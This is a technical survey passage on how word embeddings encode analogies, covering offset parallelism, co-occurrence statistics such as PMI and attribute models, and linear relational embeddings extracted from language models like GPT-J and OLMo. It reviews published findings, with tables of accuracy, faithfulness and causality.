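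The offsets of the correct pairs are both (10, 0), so their cosine is 1. If we wrongly pair France with Beijing and China with Paris, the offsets are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine is still 0.98. Most of the parallelism comes from the step between the region of countries and the region of capitals. A high score could mean only that the vectors separate countries from capitals, without encoding which capital belongs to which country.

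The second measure, the pairing consistency score, deals with this by comparing correct pairs with wrong ones:

1. Compute the cosine between every two offsets in the relation.
2. Keep the first word of each pair but shuffle the second words, so that no pair is correct, and compute the cosines again.
3. Find the probability that a cosine picked at random from the correct pairs is higher than one picked at random from the shuffled pairs.
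4. Repeat with 50 different shuffles and take the average.

A score of 0.5 means that correct pairs are no more parallel than wrong ones, and a score of 1 means that they are always more parallel. Suppose "France" is the sum of a country part and a French part, and "Paris" is the sum of a capital part and the same French part. Subtracting one from the other cancels the French part. If "France" is wrongly paired with "Beijing", a French part and a Chinese part remain after the subtraction. The score therefore tests whether the two words in a pair share a component, which is an assumption of the argument from transfer.

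The results for word2vec, averaged over the ten relations of each type in the Bigger Analogy Test Set, were as follows.

| Type of relation | Example | Concentration, correct pairs | Concentration, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | student : students | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation | home : homeless | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Facts | Athens : Greece | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
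| Word meaning | sofa : couch | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

For inflection, the offsets are clearly more parallel in correct pairs than in shuffled ones, but their average cosine of 0.295 is well below what the rule would need without the exclusion. For facts, shuffling the pairs hardly lowers the concentration. When Fournier and colleagues combined first words from one factual relation with second words from another, the concentration was 0.260, higher than for real facts. Relations such as synonymy and part-whole show almost no concentration. These are averages, so individual relations may have higher or lower values. The group of facts includes animal sounds and the colors of things as well as capitals.

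The pattern was broadly similar in five other sets of word embeddings. All six scored between 0.65 and 0.92 for inflection but no higher than 0.67 for facts. Numberbatch, which includes information from a database of general knowledge, scored highest on every type. On the standard test, with the exclusion, its accuracy on inflection questions was only 36%, compared with 69% for word2vec. Ranking the embeddings by analogy accuracy would have put Numberbatch next to last, even though it was the most consistent.

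Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov (2017), in *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality*, reached a different conclusion about factual relations. They gave the rule one point if the right answer came first in its list, half a point if second, a third if third, and so on. They then subtracted the score from listing the words nearest to b or to a\*, whichever was higher. Over 152,251 analogies, the average gain was 0.42 for relations between named entities, such as countries and capitals, 0.35 for inflection and 0.11 for word formation. It was zero for other relations of meaning, although pairs of male and female words did well.

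These findings are compatible. The offset from France to Paris leads toward capitals in general, and Beijing is the capital most similar to China. The offset and similarity together give the right answer, which neither would have given alone. The offset then encodes something like the category "capital city", and similarity matches the capital to the country. That would produce both the large gains over similarity in Finley and colleagues' comparison and a pairing consistency barely above chance. It would also explain why LRCos does so well, since it works the same way.

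Direct measures have not replaced the older test, partly because they need many word pairs. *[b] = [d]* (2026) looks for the same arithmetic in models trained on recorded speech, where the vector for the sound "b" should equal the vector for "d" minus the one for "t" plus the one for "p". The paper calls offset-based tests more robust but uses them only as a secondary check. On one of its two sets of recordings, those tests would have left 36 of 236 analogies to test.

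### Parallelograms and people's judgments

Showing that offsets are parallel does not show that they match what people mean by "the same relation". Across 846 problems, Peterson and colleagues found that similarity to b predicted people's own completions slightly better than the parallelogram did. Where the two methods ranked a human answer differently, similarity ranked it higher in 57% of cases with GloVe vectors and 54% with word2vec. The two methods predicted the most common answer about equally well.

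Ratings are a better guide than completions to what people recognize as a good analogy. Liu and colleagues recruited 390 people to rate answers from humans and six language models, judging how similar the two relations were on a scale from 1 to 7. For each analogy, Liu and colleagues also computed the cosine between the two offsets in GloVe. This doesn't require searching for a nearest word, so neither excluding the input words nor a crowded neighborhood can distort the result.

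The standardized coefficient of 0.19 for GloVe means that answers whose offsets were one standard deviation more parallel tended to be rated about a fifth of a standard deviation higher. This effect is modest, about as strong as the preference for rarer words, but it was not due merely to people's worst answers. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common human answer with the most common model answer, the models were no longer better overall, but the answer with more nearly parallel offsets still tended to get the higher rating. However, answers of the right general kind, such as a capital where the analogy calls for a capital, will tend to have both more nearly parallel offsets and better ratings. The study has no control like Fournier and colleagues' shuffled pairs to separate this from a match between the right two words.

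Liu and colleagues also adjusted the GloVe vectors to bring known analogies closer to forming parallelograms, after removing word pairs that appeared in the test analogies. The parallelogram's first guess then matched a human completion 9.8% of the time, up from 4.8%, and its correlation with the ratings rose from 0.16 to 0.24. Ranking by similarity to b still gave a better average rank, but Liu and colleagues point out that 1% of the human answers account for half of the parallelogram's average rank. The parallelogram does well near the top of the list but ranks a few human answers very low. This does not fully answer Peterson and colleagues, who counted how often each method gave the better rank. A few very low ranks barely affect such a count.

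The link between ratings and parallel offsets was much weaker in the language models' own hidden states. That result was for words read on their own, using vectors from every fourth layer, and the link was weaker still for words read within the analogy. The study did not alter any hidden states, so it cannot rule out that some layer uses an offset, but it gives no reason to think that the models solve analogies by adding and subtracting vectors.

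Peterson and colleagues found a further problem, which better vectors would not fix. The cosine between two offsets is the same in either order, but people's similarity judgments sometimes depend on the order. People rated the similarity of the relations 6.10 out of 7 when they saw "hairdresser : comb" before "pitcher : baseball", but 4.84 in the opposite order. This may be because "pitcher : baseball" on its own makes people think of a position in a sport, and they think of a person handling an object only after seeing the hairdresser. Ratings differed significantly between the two orders in 75 of 500 such comparisons, when about 25 would be expected by chance.

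A related problem arises with three pairs. People accept that nurse is to patient as mother is to baby, and that mother is to baby as frog is to tadpole, but not that nurse is to patient as frog is to tadpole. If the first two offsets are nearly parallel, and so are the second and third, then the first and third must be close to parallel too. People's judgments violated this constraint to a statistically significant degree in nine of the twelve sets of three pairs that Peterson and colleagues tested. A mother both cares for her baby and gave birth to it, and the other pair determines which relation people have in mind, but the offset from "mother" to "baby" is the same in every comparison.

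## How word statistics produce parallel offsets

Offsets are sometimes closer to parallel than expected by chance, most clearly for inflection, although training never rewards a model for making them parallel. The parallelism must come from some regularity in which words appear near which others, and whether an offset means anything depends partly on what that regularity is.

### Pointwise mutual information

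Two words co-occur when they appear within a few words of each other. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for how common the words are by comparing how often they co-occur with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))]

Here P(w, c) is the share of all neighboring pairs that consist of w and c, P(w) is the share with w as the first word, and P(c) is the share with c as the second. Suppose a text yields a million pairs, 1,000 with "queen" as the first word and 2,000 with "crown" as the second. If the words were unrelated, we would expect 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 pairs of "queen" and "crown". If the text has 40 such pairs, 20 times the expected number, the PMI is log 20, or about 3.0. A PMI of zero means the two words co-occur as often as expected by chance.

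Listing a word's PMI with every word in the vocabulary gives a very long word vector, one row of a huge table. Skip-gram approximates this table with much shorter vectors. It gives each word two vectors, one for the word itself and one for its appearances as a neighbor. In the usual version, training mixes each real pair with k pairs whose second word is random, and the model estimates the probability that a pair is real as 1 / (1 + e^(−w·c)). Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that the best value for the dot product is

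w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

In the example, with k = 5, "queen" and "crown" form 40 real pairs and about 5 × 2 = 10 random ones, so the best estimate of the probability that a pair is real is 40/50 = 0.8. The formula gives 0.8 when the dot product is log 4, which equals log 20 − log 5.

The result is exact only if the vectors are long enough for every dot product to take its best value independently of the others. Levy and Goldberg used a vocabulary of 189,533 words, so vectors of ordinary length could not give every dot product its best value, and training favors accuracy on frequent pairs. With k = 5, vectors of 100 numbers missed the best possible training score by 39%, and vectors of 1,000 numbers by 7%.

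GloVe is less closely tied to PMI. It adds a learned constant for each word to the dot product and fits the sum to the logarithm of the co-occurrence count. If the constants matched the logarithms of the words' frequencies, the dot product would differ from the PMI only by a fixed amount. Allen and Hospedales (2019) note in *Analogies Explained* that the constants also allow other solutions.

### The ratio condition

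Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, looked for the source of vector arithmetic in ratios of co-occurrence probabilities. In their data, words that distinguish ice from steam have ratios far from 1. "Solid" is 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" is only 0.085 times as likely. The ratio is closer to 1 for "water" (1.36), which is related to both, and "fashion" (0.96), which is related to neither.

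For the analogy between king and queen and man and woman, the corresponding condition is that every context word χ satisfies

P(χ | king) / P(χ | queen) = P(χ | man) / P(χ | woman)

where P(χ | king) is the probability that a neighbor of "king" is χ. If "he" is four times as common near "king" as near "queen", it must also be four times as common near "man" as near "woman". "Throne" can be common near "king" and rare near "man", as long as both ratios are about 1.

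Since PMI(w, χ) = log P(χ | w) − log P(χ), taking logarithms gives

PMI(king, χ) − PMI(queen, χ) = PMI(man, χ) − PMI(woman, χ)

The two offsets are the same in every coordinate, so the four rows of the PMI table form a perfect parallelogram. A perfect parallelogram also implies the ratio condition, so the condition restates the puzzle as a fact about text without explaining why text satisfies it. Korchinski and Bahri add that the condition does not specify how closely real text must satisfy it, how long the vectors must be or which analogies a model will learn first.

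### Analogies as paraphrases

Allen and Hospedales tried to derive the parallelogram from a relation of meaning they call paraphrasing. The word "king" paraphrases the set {man, royal} if other words appear near "king" with the same probabilities as they do near places where "man" and "royal" appear together. If "man" and "royal" also occur independently of each other, both overall and near any given context word, their PMI rows add up to the row for "king".

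An analogy needs a paraphrase between two pairs, {king, woman} and {queen, man}. Allen and Hospedales proved that, for PMI rows,

queen = king − man + woman + paraphrase error + dependence error

For a context word χ, the paraphrase error is log [P(χ | queen, man) / P(χ | king, woman)]. The dependence error measures how much the two pairs, "king" and "woman" versus "queen" and "man", differ in how often their words occur together relative to how often they would if they were independent. The equation with these two error terms holds for any four words, including four that form no analogy, so it explains the parallelogram only if the errors are small for words that do form one.

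Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, measured the paraphrase error in 100 million characters of Wikipedia text. Only 16% of the word pairs that the theory depends on, such as "king" and "woman", appeared together within a window of five words. The error is undefined for the rest. Yet word2vec vectors trained on the same text with the same window solved analogies about as well as expected.

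For pairs that did co-occur, Fournier and Dunbar compared each with about 100 million other pairs of common words and ranked them by paraphrase error. If the analogy works because {king, woman} paraphrases {queen, man}, then {queen, man} should rank near the top. In the most favorable of 30 relations, the correct pair ranked about 727,000th on average, and for most relations the average was in the millions. Some of the error must be noise, since counts of three words together are sparse in a text of this size. Allen and Hospedales had assumed a corpus large enough to avoid this problem. But word2vec learned its offsets from the same sparse text, so a theory of those offsets should not depend on word combinations that rarely appear in it.

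### Words as bundles of attributes

Korchinski and Bahri, working with Dhruva Karkada and Matthieu Wyart, need only counts of two words at a time. Their model describes each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal, female or plural, with the value +1 for yes and −1 for no. Each attribute raises or lowers the co-occurrence of two words independently of the others. In the simplest version, where yes and no are equally common, an attribute of strength s multiplies co-occurrence by 1 + s if two words agree on it and by 1 − s if they differ. The ratio inside the PMI is then a product with one factor for each attribute:

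P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) = (1 + s₁a₁b₁)(1 + s₂a₂b₂) …

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the attributes of word i, and b₁, b₂ and so on are those of word j. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Since ab is always +1 or −1, the logarithm of each factor equals a constant plus γab, with γ = ½ log [(1 + s) / (1 − s)]. Therefore

PMI(i, j) = constant + γ₁a₁b₁ + γ₂a₂b₂ + …

Apart from the constant, this is the dot product of two vectors with one coordinate for each attribute (√γ₁a₁, √γ₂a₂, ...). Changing one attribute of a word changes one coordinate by a fixed amount, whatever the word's other attributes are. King minus man therefore equals queen minus woman exactly. Real attributes are rarely balanced (few words are royal, for example), but Korchinski and Bahri show that the result also holds when fewer words have an attribute than lack it.

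A vocabulary of just "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" shows what the logarithm contributes. Let royal have strength 0.5 and female 0.2. "King" and "queen" agree on royal and differ on female, so their ratio is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The ratio is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 for "king" and "man", which differ only on royal, and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for "king" and "woman", which differ on both. The ratio condition holds. Near "man", for instance, the ratio for "king" is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times the ratio for "queen", and the ratio for "man" is 1.8/1.2 = 1.5 times the ratio for "woman".

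With logarithms, γ is 0.549 for royal and 0.203 for female, and the square roots give coordinates of ±0.74 and ±0.45. King − man + woman is

(0.74, −0.45) − (−0.74, −0.45) + (−0.74, 0.45) = (0.74, 0.45)

which is queen. Without logarithms, multiplying out the two factors gives

(1 + 0.5a₁b₁)(1 + 0.2a₂b₂) = 1 + 0.5a₁b₁ + 0.2a₂b₂ + 0.1(a₁a₂)(b₁b₂)

The last term needs an extra coordinate for the product of the two attributes, royal and female. The table shows each word's coordinates, with the size of one unit in the last two rows.

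| | Royal | Female | Royal × female |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| woman | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| king | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| queen | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| king − man + woman | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Unit with logarithms | 0.74 | 0.45 | none |
| Unit with raw ratios | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

On the product coordinate, the computed point is at −3 units and queen is at +1. With raw ratios, the point is closer to king (a distance of 1.10) than to queen (1.26).

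Shorter vectors can avoid the problem by dropping the product coordinate, but only when it is the smallest, which may not be true if strengths vary widely. Two attributes of strength 0.9 and 0.8 have a product of 0.72, which is larger than a single attribute of strength 0.2, so vectors long enough to include the weak attribute also include the unwanted product. The logarithm removes all the products. Skip-gram has the logarithm for an unrelated reason, because its training task is to estimate the probability that a pair is real.

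The model also predicts the order in which analogies appear as vectors gain dimensions. With only the royal coordinate, king and queen are the same point. The analogy has a unique answer only once a second coordinate represents the weaker female attribute.

### Comparison with Wikipedia

To test the model, Korchinski and Bahri built vectors directly from co-occurrences of 10,000 words in Wikipedia and ran the standard analogy test. Vectors built from logarithms always scored higher than those built from raw ratios, as the model predicts. Accuracy rose at different vector lengths for different categories of analogy. The strengths of the directions in the Wikipedia table varied widely, which counts against an earlier theory that word vectors spread out equally in all directions.

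Real languages lack words for most combinations of attributes. In a simulation with 12 attributes, and therefore 4,096 possible words, Korchinski and Bahri kept a random 15% of the words and added noise to the counts. This left less than 3% of the original table of counts, but the vectors still solved analogies very well.

The Wikipedia results support the role of the logarithm more directly than they support the assumption that attributes act independently. If that assumption held exactly, offsets within a relation would be exactly parallel, but Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar found an average cosine of about 0.3 even for inflection. Words with several senses are one likely reason. "Queen" is also a chess piece, a bee and a rock band, so its contexts differ from those of "king" in ways unrelated to the difference between "woman" and "man". The model is best taken as an account of the shared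 part of the offsets, with the rest treated as noise.

### Removing the word pairs

Word vectors can solve analogies even when the pairs that exemplify a relation never occur together in the training text. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) showed this in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, using three billion words of web text. For each relation, they replaced every sentence that contained both words of a pair, such as "Lisbon" and "Portugal", with two new sentences that each contained one of the words. This kept the words about as frequent as before. In a stricter version, they replaced every sentence containing any two words from the relation's vocabulary, so that "Lisbon" could not occur with "Spain" or "Madrid" either. They then trained new word2vec vectors on each altered text.

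| Relation | Original text | Pairs replaced | Harsher version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family (king : queen) | 91.1% | 82.0% | 72.9% |
| Nationalities | 86.4% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Common capitals | 61.7% | 52.4% | 51.6% |
| All capitals | 49.4% | 32.7% | 33.6% |
| US cities | 14.1% | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| Currencies | 8.7% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| Average | 51.9% | 43.9% | 42.7% |

Most of the accuracy remains after the removal. In the harsher version, the average on 20 relations from the Bigger Analogy Test Set fell only from 18.3% to 16.0%. The scoring excludes the question's words as answers, so similarity accounts for part of the accuracy both before and after the removal.

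Removing the sentences reduced accuracy on capitals around the world by about a third. For the capital of Spain, Madrid now ranked fifth, with Barcelona and Valencia in the top two places. The offset still pointed from countries toward cities, but the evidence that singled out Madrid had weakened. This fits the earlier finding that for facts, the offset mostly encodes a category, while similarity matches the particular words.

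In the attribute model, the pairs matter little because they are so few. With eight attributes there are 256 words, and each has one partner that differs from it only in gender. Blanking out these pairs removes 256 of 65,536 entries, or 0.4% of the table. All the other entries still show the effect of the attribute. When Korchinski and Bahri blanked out the corresponding entries in the Wikipedia table, accuracy on analogies barely fell.

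The same thing happens with attributes that vary continuously. Word vectors for the months form a circle in calendar order. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that the circle remains even when all co-occurrences between months are removed. The order comes from how the months co-occur with other words. For example, "ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" the other way around. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to reconstruct the calendar, but number words were not.

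### What the parallel offsets reflect

One reading of these results is that text statistics carry information about real attributes of things. December is close to January and far from July, and the vectors reproduce this even when no sentence mentions two months. Karkada and colleagues found something similar for the 48 contiguous US states. In both word vectors and language models, the states' positions along the main directions of variation change gradually across the map. When hundreds of otherwise unrelated words show the same pattern, the natural explanation is a common cause, here the seasons or the layout of the country. On this reading, the offset from "man" to "woman" reflects a difference between men and women that affects what people write about them.

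The second reading is that the geometry reflects only how people use words. In the attribute model, an attribute can be any factor that consistently changes a word's neighbors, whether or not it belongs to the thing the word names. For example, the British spellings "colour" and "centre" presumably occur more often near "London" and "Parliament" than "color" and "center" do. If so, the model predicts that the offset from "color" to "colour" will be nearly parallel to the offset from "center" to "centre", although both spellings in each pair name the same thing. Stereotypes can also produce parallel offsets, whether or not they are true, because they affect what people write.

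Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend this second line of thought to categories, such as owls being birds and birds being animals. Other researchers had found that the step from "animal" to "bird" in a language model is nearly at right angles to the direction for "animal". They explained this by its function, since a model should be able to change a bird into a fish without changing how strongly it represents an animal. Nava and Wyart obtained nearly the same angles from a formula in which words co-occur less the further apart they are in a tree of categories. They checked the predicted geometry in word2vec and in Google's language model Gemma 2B, and concluded that this organization "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it".

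That conclusion is better supported for word2vec, where the link from counts to vectors is mathematical, than for Gemma, where the evidence is a resemblance. Still, if co-occurrence alone produces the geometry, finding that geometry in a network is not evidence that the network uses it.

The two readings share much of the same causal story, in which things have attributes, those attributes influence what people write, and training compresses the resulting counts into vectors. The spelling example shows that an offset can be regular without corresponding to any attribute of the things named, so parallelism alone cannot establish the first reading. The months show that usage can preserve the structure of the world in detail, so it would be wrong to dismiss the vectors as mere records of word order. Whether an offset that tracks an attribute through usage is also about that attribute depends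 on what determines content, which cannot be established from the counts.

In the attribute model, the parallelogram's compositional structure also comes from the text. "Female" makes the same contribution to every word's vector, as a symbol should, but only because the attribute has the same effect on every word's neighbors in the text. Skip-gram learns this regularity from its data, and a table of logarithms computed from the same text has it too, without any network.

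## Factual relations as linear maps inside language models

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar found that, in the word embeddings they tested, the offsets between factually related words were hardly more parallel than the offsets between shuffled pairs. Language models still recall many facts correctly, so they must get from France to Paris in some way that a fixed offset does not capture. A matrix can represent relations that an offset cannot, and for some relations a single matrix reproduces most of a language model's answers.

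### Why a relation may need a matrix

Many cities lie in the same country, and no constant offset can take all of them there. If Paris + r = France and Lyon + r = France, then Paris and Lyon both equal France − r, so they must be the same vector. Take these made-up vectors:

Paris = (1, 1), Lyon = (1, 0), France = (1, 2)

The offset from Paris to France is (0, 1). Adding it to Lyon gives (1, 1), which is Paris.

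A matrix can ignore the coordinate in which the two cities differ. A linear relational embedding (LRE) is a map of the form

LRE(s) = Ws + b

where s is the vector for the subject (here a city), W is a matrix and b is a constant vector. Suppose that W keeps the first coordinate and replaces the second with zero, and that b is (0, 2). Then

Paris: (1, 1) → (1, 0) → (1, 2)
Lyon: (1, 0) → (1, 0) → (1, 2)

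and both cities reach France. The same map takes Rome at (3, 1) and Milan at (3, 0) to Italy at (3, 2). A matrix can also represent "opposite of", which no nonzero offset can. Reversing the sign of one coordinate takes "old" to "young", and doing it again leads back to "old".

Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed this scheme around 2000, with a matrix for each relation and no constant. Finding LREs in a language model would be interesting because language models, unlike Paccanaro and Hinton's system, are not designed to represent relations this way.

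In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so a matrix that maps one hidden state to another has almost 17 million entries. Countless matrices of that size fit any eight examples perfectly, so only a test on new subjects is evidence that a matrix captures the relation.

### Extracting a map from GPT-J

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether an ordinary language model computes something close to an LRE when it completes a sentence such as "Miles Davis plays the". They mainly studied GPT-J, a model from 2021 with six billion parameters. Earlier research had suggested that a model's first layers add facts about a subject to the hidden state at the end of the subject's name, and that later layers pick out the fact that the sentence calls for. Their method has five steps:

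1. They give the model the sentence, preceded by seven completed examples of the same relation, and record two hidden states. The subject state s comes from an earlier layer, at the last token of "Miles Davis" (a token is a word or a piece of one). The output state o comes from the end of the sentence, and the model converts it into the next word, "trumpet".
2. They treat everything the model does between these two states as a function F, so that F(s) = o.
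3. They compute the Jacobian of F, a matrix that records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly.
4. If W is the Jacobian at a particular subject s₀, then F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀). This has the form Ws + b, with b = F(s₀) − Ws₀.
5. They repeat this for eight subjects and average the eight matrices and the eight constants.

A single-number example shows how the approximation in step 4 works. If F(s) = s² and s₀ = 3, the slope is 6 and the approximation is 9 + 6(s − 3). At s = 3.1 it gives 9.6, very close to the true 9.61, but at s = 5 it gives 21 instead of 25. GPT-J's computation is highly nonlinear, so an approximation made at eight musicians may not work for a ninth. If it does, F must be nearly linear across the relation. A trained probe might learn the relation from its training data, but the Jacobian is calculated directly from the model's own computation,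 without any training.

W underestimates how much the output changes. In four relations that Hernandez and colleagues checked, the true change along the path from one subject to another was 2.5 to 4.3 times the predicted change. They attribute this to a step in the model that rescales hidden states to a standard size. To compensate, they multiply W by a constant β, which they set to 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J.

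An LRE's faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which it gives the same top answer as the full model. Hernandez and colleagues measured it for 47 relations, using only cases in which GPT-J itself answered correctly. Faithfulness was above 60% for 48% of the relations. The table shows some of their results. Its last column gives the success rate of the causal test described below.

| Relation | Different answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
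|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Occupation to typical gender | 2 | 98% | 100% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| Country to currency | 23 | 58% | 98% |
| Star to constellation | 31 | 41% | 27% |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 36% | 68% |
| Person to mother | 962 | 14% | 39% |
| Company to CEO | 287 | 6% | 31% |

An offset-only version, which adds the average difference between o and s to the subject state, did clearly worse than the LRE. This test differs from the parallelogram test because s and o come from different layers, but it shows that a constant shift poorly describes how the model gets from s to o. Applying the LRE to the subject's input embedding, before any layer had processed it, also worked badly. The map therefore depends on facts that the early layers add, not only on the subject's name.

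GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of dozens of companies, yet no linear method reproduced more than 6% of those answers at any layer. The relations with the lowest scores mostly have people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly in one layer. A model can therefore recall a relation reliably even when this method finds no linear map for it.

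### Changing the answer by editing the subject

Even a faithful map could describe a pattern that the model does not use. To find out, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards. Suppose they want GPT-J to answer "guitar", as it does for Cat Stevens, when the sentence is about Miles Davis. If o = Ws + b for Davis and o′ = Ws′ + b for Stevens, subtracting gives o′ − o = W(s′ − s). The required change to the subject state is therefore

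Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

The matrix in the example with French cities has no inverse because it discards the second coordinate, but one can still reverse the part it keeps. The difference between Italy and France is (2, 0). Adding this to Lyon gives (3, 0), which is Milan. Hernandez and colleagues similarly reverse W only in the directions where it has a large effect. In the other directions, W shrinks differences almost to nothing, so reversing it would magnify noise.

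After the edit, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live with his band". Causality, the share of edits that make the new answer the model's first choice, averaged 81% across relations, compared with 59% for faithfulness. For the relations examined in detail, the edit worked about as well as replacing the whole subject state with the other subject's.

This rules out the possibility that the subject state contains the answer only in a form that nothing uses, like the random numbers in the word counter of the first section. It is weaker evidence that the LRE describes how the model uses the subject state. The Jacobian records which changes to that state affect the output most, so edits based on it can work even if the linear approximation is inaccurate farther from that state. For currencies, the edits succeeded 98% of the time although the map predicted only 58% of the answers.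 Hernandez and colleagues also chose the layer and the number of directions for each relation to maximize causality. The score measures only whether the new answer comes first, so an edit that also changed Miles Davis's birthplace would count as a success.

The maps can also recover answers that the model does not give. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had GPT-J complete the sentence. It gave the true answer 2% of the time. Applying the relation's LRE to the model's state at the last mention of the subject gave the true answer 54% of the time. So "London" could often still be read from the state for "England" when the model was about to write "Oslo".

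### What faithfulness counts as success

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same spread in OLMo-3-7B, a much newer model. Its LRE for capitals had a faithfulness of 87.5%, and its LRE for people's fathers had 7.5%. The figure for capitals is weaker evidence than it looks because the data set has only 24 countries, and the map's output matched the model's for 21 of them. Those 24 include the eight countries used as examples in the prompt and the eight used to compute the map, so not all the test subjects were new.

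Several features of the test can raise faithfulness even if the relation isn't linearly encoded. If a relation has only a few possible answers, a map can often be right without using much information about the subject. In the experiments on GPT-J, setting β to zero removes the subject from the formula, so the map gives the same answer for every subject. It still agreed with the model 17% of the time on average. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) drops the relation between landmarks and continents because the answer is Antarctica for 74% of the landmarks. Merullo, Smith and colleagues, who wrote the paper, also prefer causality to faithfulness as a measure, since a model that keeps giving the same answer is easy to imitate.

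Faithfulness measures only whether the first token of the LRE's answer matches the first token of the model's. Asked where people went to university, OLMo-3-7B began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people. An LRE that also produces "University" counts as faithful, even if the model was about to write "University of Chicago" and the LRE contains nothing about Chicago. For presidents' birth years, faithfulness was 100% because OLMo treats the space before a number as a separate token, so the model and the LRE both answered with a space. Faithfulness fell to 74% after Rohweder and colleagues moved the space into the prompt.

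They also chose the layer and β separately for each relation, from 36 combinations, using the same subjects on which they then reported faithfulness. Some of the reported success may therefore come from settings that happened to suit those subjects, especially in relations with few subjects.

The method can also miss linear encoding that exists. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict how a model would answer a question about a sentence, such as what tense it is in, from the model's hidden state for the sentence alone. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the probe predicted the models' answers well for tense and truthfulness. The Jacobian method came close to the probe only for truthfulness, so a low score for an LRE does not prove that no linear map exists. However, the probes had thousands of training sentences,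 and the questions had at most 20 possible answers, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a linear map exists from companies to their CEOs.

Valer and colleagues also note that a probe's success is least informative when a model gives the same answer to every input, because a matrix of zeros and a suitable constant then reproduce that answer exactly. They therefore measure how much a model's answers vary before drawing conclusions from a probe. When they asked Gemma whether sentences were subjective, its answers were so uniform that predicting them was almost trivial.

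### Predicting success without the relation

Rohweder and colleagues propose that "capital of" has a better LRE than "father of" because of the subjects involved, not because it is a simpler relation. Perhaps the state for "France" already makes "Paris" easy to produce before any question about capitals comes up, while the state for a typical person does not do the same for their father's name.

To test this, they built a tool they call the entity lens. They put a subject into the neutral prompt "[name] is known for" and compute Jacobians as before, using eight other subjects of the same type, such as eight other countries. They write J_i for the Jacobian at the i-th of these reference subjects and s_i for its hidden state. For a new subject with state s, the main version of the lens computes

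average of J_i(s − s_i)

Subtracting the reference states removes what the subject shares with others of its type. Converting the result into words gives a ranking of the whole vocabulary. For Russia, words like "vodka" and "Kremlin" should rank above words like "Europe".

They then looked up how high the lens ranked the model's answer to the question about the relation. The answer typically ranked about 7th for capitals and about 5,100th for fathers. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with the faithfulness of the LREs at ρ = 0.74. (Spearman's ρ is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.) The lens uses the same prompt and calculation for every relation. The correlation remained when they controlled for how many subjects share an answer and how common the answers are as words.

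A separate check supports their reading of the lens. They had the model write freely about each subject and counted how often the answer came up. In 14 relations where they could measure this, answers that came up more often in free writing also appeared more often among the lens's top five words (ρ = 0.57).

The lens is less accurate at the extremes. The LREs for fathers, mothers and CEOs were even less faithful than it predicted, while those for relations with few possible answers tended to be more faithful. Within a single relation, it only weakly predicted which facts the LRE would get right, with a median correlation of 0.24. Rohweder and colleagues trace some of these failures to the model confusing one person with another. For an actor named Barry Sobel, the lens returned words such as "Jewish" and "Israel", probably because the model associated the surname with the rabbi Henry Sobel.

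The correlation also varied across the seven models tested, from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.74 in OLMo-3-7B. In Qwen3-8B, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 depending on the wording of the neutral prompt, and converting the subject state directly into words, without a Jacobian, predicted faithfulness better than the lens did. That last result weakens the case for the lens but not for the hypothesis behind it, because the direct method does not use the relation either.

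### How often the training text mentions a fact

Merullo and colleagues looked to the training text to explain the differences between relations. They counted how often each fact's subject and answer occurred in the same passage of the older OLMo models' training data, and compared the counts with the causality of the LREs. Causality correlated more strongly with these counts (0.82) than with how often the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59) occurred.

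Causality was usually above 90% once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred in the training data about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. This held no matter when in training a relation passed the threshold. A statistical model could also use the quality of the LREs to predict how often an answer occurred in the training data, and its predictions were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time.

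A model can learn facts without forming a good linear relational embedding (LRE), as OLMo-7B did with stars and their constellations. The names in these pairs co-occurred only about 21 times on average. Given a few examples, the model still named the right constellation for 84% of the stars, but the LRE's causality was only 44%. Only one other relation of the 24 had an accuracy far above its causality.

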